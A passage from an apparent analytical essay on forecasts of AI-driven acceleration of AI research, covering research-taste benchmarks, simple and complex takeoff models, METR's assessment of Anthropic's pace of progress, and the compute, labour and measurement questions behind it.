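TasteVal sets the problem in advance, so it doesn't measure how well AI chooses problems. Jaffe and Sherburn have to assume that AI is improving at this as quickly as at the skills TasteVal does measure. They acknowledge that their results are upper bounds if it is improving more slowly.

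Suppose overall taste depends equally on choosing problems and on designing experiments, so that doubling both doubles overall taste. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points and the choice of problems improves half as fast, overall taste doubles about every 6.1 points. If the choice of problems doesn't improve at all, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed before TasteVal.

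Models currently seem worse at choosing research problems than at solving them, but this doesn't show how fast they are improving. Their ability to choose problems could catch up quickly. It could also stay behind, because a company may need months to find out whether it chose a good problem, which leaves little feedback for training AI to choose better.

### A model without research taste

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model by Thomas Kwa with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's model treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill, which helps show how much a forecast depends on modeling taste separately. Its other assumptions are mostly cautious, including that AI never automates research completely and that people remain the bottleneck on every task AI can't do.

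If AI automates a fraction f of research tasks, people can focus on the rest, and effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model then raises labour to a small power to account for diminishing returns. With a typical power of about 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

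The model still predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research in 2032, and that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035. Compute growth contributes more to this increase than labour growth does. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

The result suggests that AI research could speed up enormously within a decade even if AI never gets better at choosing experiments. But a takeoff within months would have to rely mostly on existing chips, so taste in choosing experiments would matter. Kwa therefore treats the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not how fast progress would be afterwards, and notes that superhuman taste could make the takeoff faster.

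Kwa was also concerned that the AI Futures Model depends too heavily on uncertain parameters. One of them describes whether the length of tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model is most sensitive to how quickly better AI automates more tasks and to β, which describes how fast ideas get harder to find, so using it doesn't remove the uncertainty about β.

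### Time to train the next model

The August version of the AI Futures Model accounts for the time it takes to train a new AI. When researchers find a better algorithm, the company has to train a new AI with it before that AI can help with further research. In earlier versions, each discovery improved the company's AI immediately. The added delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

More efficient experiments don't remove the delay from training each new model. Suppose a company needs three months of experiments to design its next model and three months to train it. If AI becomes ten times as efficient at experiments, the whole cycle shrinks from six months to about 3.3, so the company moves less than twice as fast. It could shorten the training run, but the new model would then be less capable. Halstead suspects that real companies have similar delays that the takeoff model misses, and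 allows for them by making a quarter of the simulated takeoffs last at least six months.

The AI Futures Model also omits two factors that would make takeoff faster: AI that speeds up the design and production of chips, and wider economic growth that could pay for more of them. In December 2025, mainly for these reasons, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years, compared with 43% in the model's output.

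### Current forecasts

In 2026, forecasters have mostly moved their predicted dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A simple calculation in the August update gives nearly the same date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. If an Automated Coder means coding 20 times as fast, the gain must grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

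These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, with no regulation or agreement slowing them down. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland, too, expects later dates than the model gives, partly because the model might contain mistakes and partly because good training data could become scarce.

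The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position more sharply. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason for the change was AI's progress in areas where computers can check the answers. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about AI research, where ideas often take far more resources to check.

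The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a November discussion reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's parameters, August 2026 | Superintelligence | median mid-2030 |
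| The same parameters with TasteVal's rate | Superintelligence | median late 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | more than 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | about 20% |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | More than 99% automation of AI research | median 2032 |
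| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 |

The forecasts describe different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree less than their headline views suggest. They agreed that the gap between 20% and just over 50% is not huge, and that either figure is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

In an earlier conversation, Erdil and another Epoch AI researcher, Matthew Barnett, disagreed mainly about whether acting independently towards goals is a much harder problem than specialised skill, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Erdil thought it was, so he expected transformative AI to take at least 30 to 35 years, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is much sooner than his earlier estimate, so he seems to have changed position considerably as well.

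If Erdil was right about where the difficulty lies, TasteVal's trend would be a poor guide to takeoff, because an agent could become far more efficient at solving the problems it is given and still need people to run a research programme. In the models, that need would delay the point when AI's taste starts to drive progress by itself, however quickly the compute multiplier grew.

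## What has been measured inside AI companies

Agents already write experiment code and watch training runs at Anthropic and OpenAI, so any effect on the pace of research should be visible there. The best available estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. AI probably caused much of this acceleration, but no company has published evidence that better-chosen experiments did.

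### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff investigated Anthropic's research from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

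Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the evidence supports fewer conclusions about open-ended work.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

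| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row shows the results when METR changes other choices, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a small acceleration. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

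The estimate also depends on when the faster period began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an April 2026 analysis by Anthropic in which growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5. If it changed with Opus 4.6, two months before Claude Mythos Preview, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but this mostly measures the jump to a single model. By October, METR had scores for several newer models, including unreleased ones, which made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

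Progress had also accelerated before companies had capable research agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, so METR's baseline period already includes the faster pace. The acceleration also shows that a new training approach can nearly double the rate of progress without agents doing the research.

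### AI, hiring or chips

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest cause.

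Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it from the public report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered. Even the full report might not show what caused the acceleration, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

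According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR in an interview that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, people now test far more ideas. This would speed up research even if the ideas were no better than before.

Suppose one idea in 20 works, and each test uses 100 GPU-hours. A researcher who needs two days to implement an idea can test five in ten working days. If an agent cuts implementation to two hours, the researcher can test 40 in the same time, and expected successes rise from 0.25 to 2. But compute use rises from 500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so each success still takes 2,000 GPU-hours on average. If AI instead helped the researcher choose ideas of which one in ten works, each success would take only 1,000 GPU-hours. The interview describes faster implementation, which requires more chips.

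Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that those extra chips account for much of what METR credited to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a good reason to give them more experimental compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

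The pace doubles if labour and compute both double, and rises by a factor of 1.46 if only labour doubles. When the two grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that share by METR's 80% puts AI's direct contribution at 44%.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this argument, because a company can give more chips to experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. However, Tadepalli's calculation assumes that additional compute doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that AI would keep its 80% share if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked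 on code."

If Anthropic added the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from them. But a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips couldn't get the same boost. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a period in which Anthropic can presumably keep adding chips. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

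Experimental compute seems to be scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI reports that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Its researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments to run, though OpenAI doesn't report how useful those were.

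### Eight times the code

Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR has estimated how much more research this represents. Suppose researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and their output depends equally on code and other work:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code increases eightfold and other work doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This formula assumes that AI doesn't help researchers think of ideas, read results or write them up. If it does, output could rise by more.

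The calculation also assumes that a new line of code is as useful as an old one, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Both assumptions are doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as extra charts or tests. The table shows how the result changes if only half of the code researchers now produce is useful, and if coding used to take more or less of their time.

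| Share of time once spent coding | Useful code up 8 times | Useful code up 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The result hardly changed when Kwa varied how easily coding and other work can replace each other. If they are strong complements, AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers must have moved most of their time into coding, so AI has sped up coding less. Kwa's central estimate, after allowing for weaknesses in the data, is a factor of about 2.5, though some of Kwa's colleagues think it should be lower.

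In Greenblatt's model, even a 2.8-fold increase in research labour would raise the pace of software progress only about 1.8-fold if experimental compute didn't change. People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

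Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result and gets a figure closer to the polls. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.) Training compute also contributes to better models, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about a factor of ten because ideas have been getting harder to find while progress has been fast.

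Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speedup of researchers would double overall progress. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, or about 40-fold. The estimates differ mostly in how strongly they assume compute and other bottlenecks limit research, so knowing that staff work faster isn't enough to determine how much faster the company is progressing.

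If labour had increased only 2.8-fold, Cotra's simple model could explain a doubling of progress only if experimental compute were between 1.4 and 3.2 times what it would otherwise have been, or if experiments were better by the same factor. This factor is not a reliable estimate of improved taste, because the code figures are from the second quarter of 2026, METR's estimate is from October, and both are so uncertain that there may be nothing extra to explain.

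### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but said it was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

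METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold meant as an early warning.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, for relying on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse answers, and for counting a missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. It still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report.

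In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that observed progress has also crossed the threshold. But a doubled pace doesn't by itself make the acceleration self-sustaining.

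### Who chooses the experiments

People still set the research priorities at OpenAI. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in all six between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. A small share of the output goes to high-level planning, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of how its staff work. But that share is a poor measure of agents' influence, since the decision to cancel a large run can fit in one sentence.

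Agents also need supervision on tasks that people have already chosen. OpenAI reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful cases on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company says it has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the company's own figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its compute. The main result, as Campbell (2026) reports it, is that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

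IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did this work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it ran fully autonomously.

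That is a very fast increase, even if Claude's ratings are somewhat generous. But Claude can lead a task that someone else chose. If a researcher tells it to find out which of two optimisers works better, Claude could lead the whole comparison without deciding that it was worth the GPU time. In April, Anthropic had described AI's contribution to its progress as mostly engineering execution, with less effect on research judgement.

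### Figures that would identify the cause

To show whether better experiments are speeding up their research, companies would need to publish more than the amount of code or the number of agents. The table lists the figures that would be most useful and what the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic provide.

| Figure | What it would help measure | Published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Human and agent working time | More labour | OpenAI gives the ratio of agent to human workdays |
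| Total experimental compute over time | More chips | OpenAI says only that its compute has grown; Anthropic gives one week's split between AI development and safety research |
| Number of experiments and compute used by each | More experiments or smaller ones | OpenAI gives the trend in experiments per active experimenter, without their size |
| Experimental compute per successful improvement | Better experiments | Nothing |
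| Success rates of ideas from agents and from people | Agents' research taste | Nothing |

Compute per successful improvement comes closest to measuring experimental efficiency, but it would need careful interpretation. If the figure stayed constant while ideas got harder to find, researchers would be choosing better experiments, but the figure wouldn't show it. The figure could also fall because agents had made the training code run faster, even if they were no better at choosing experiments.

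Comparing ideas from agents and people during the same months would avoid most of these problems. A company could put both in one queue, give each idea the same compute, and judge the results without knowing who proposed the idea. If 5% of people's ideas worked and 10% of the agents' did, about 430 experiments from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The cost would depend mainly on how small the experiments could be while still showing which ideas would help a frontier model.
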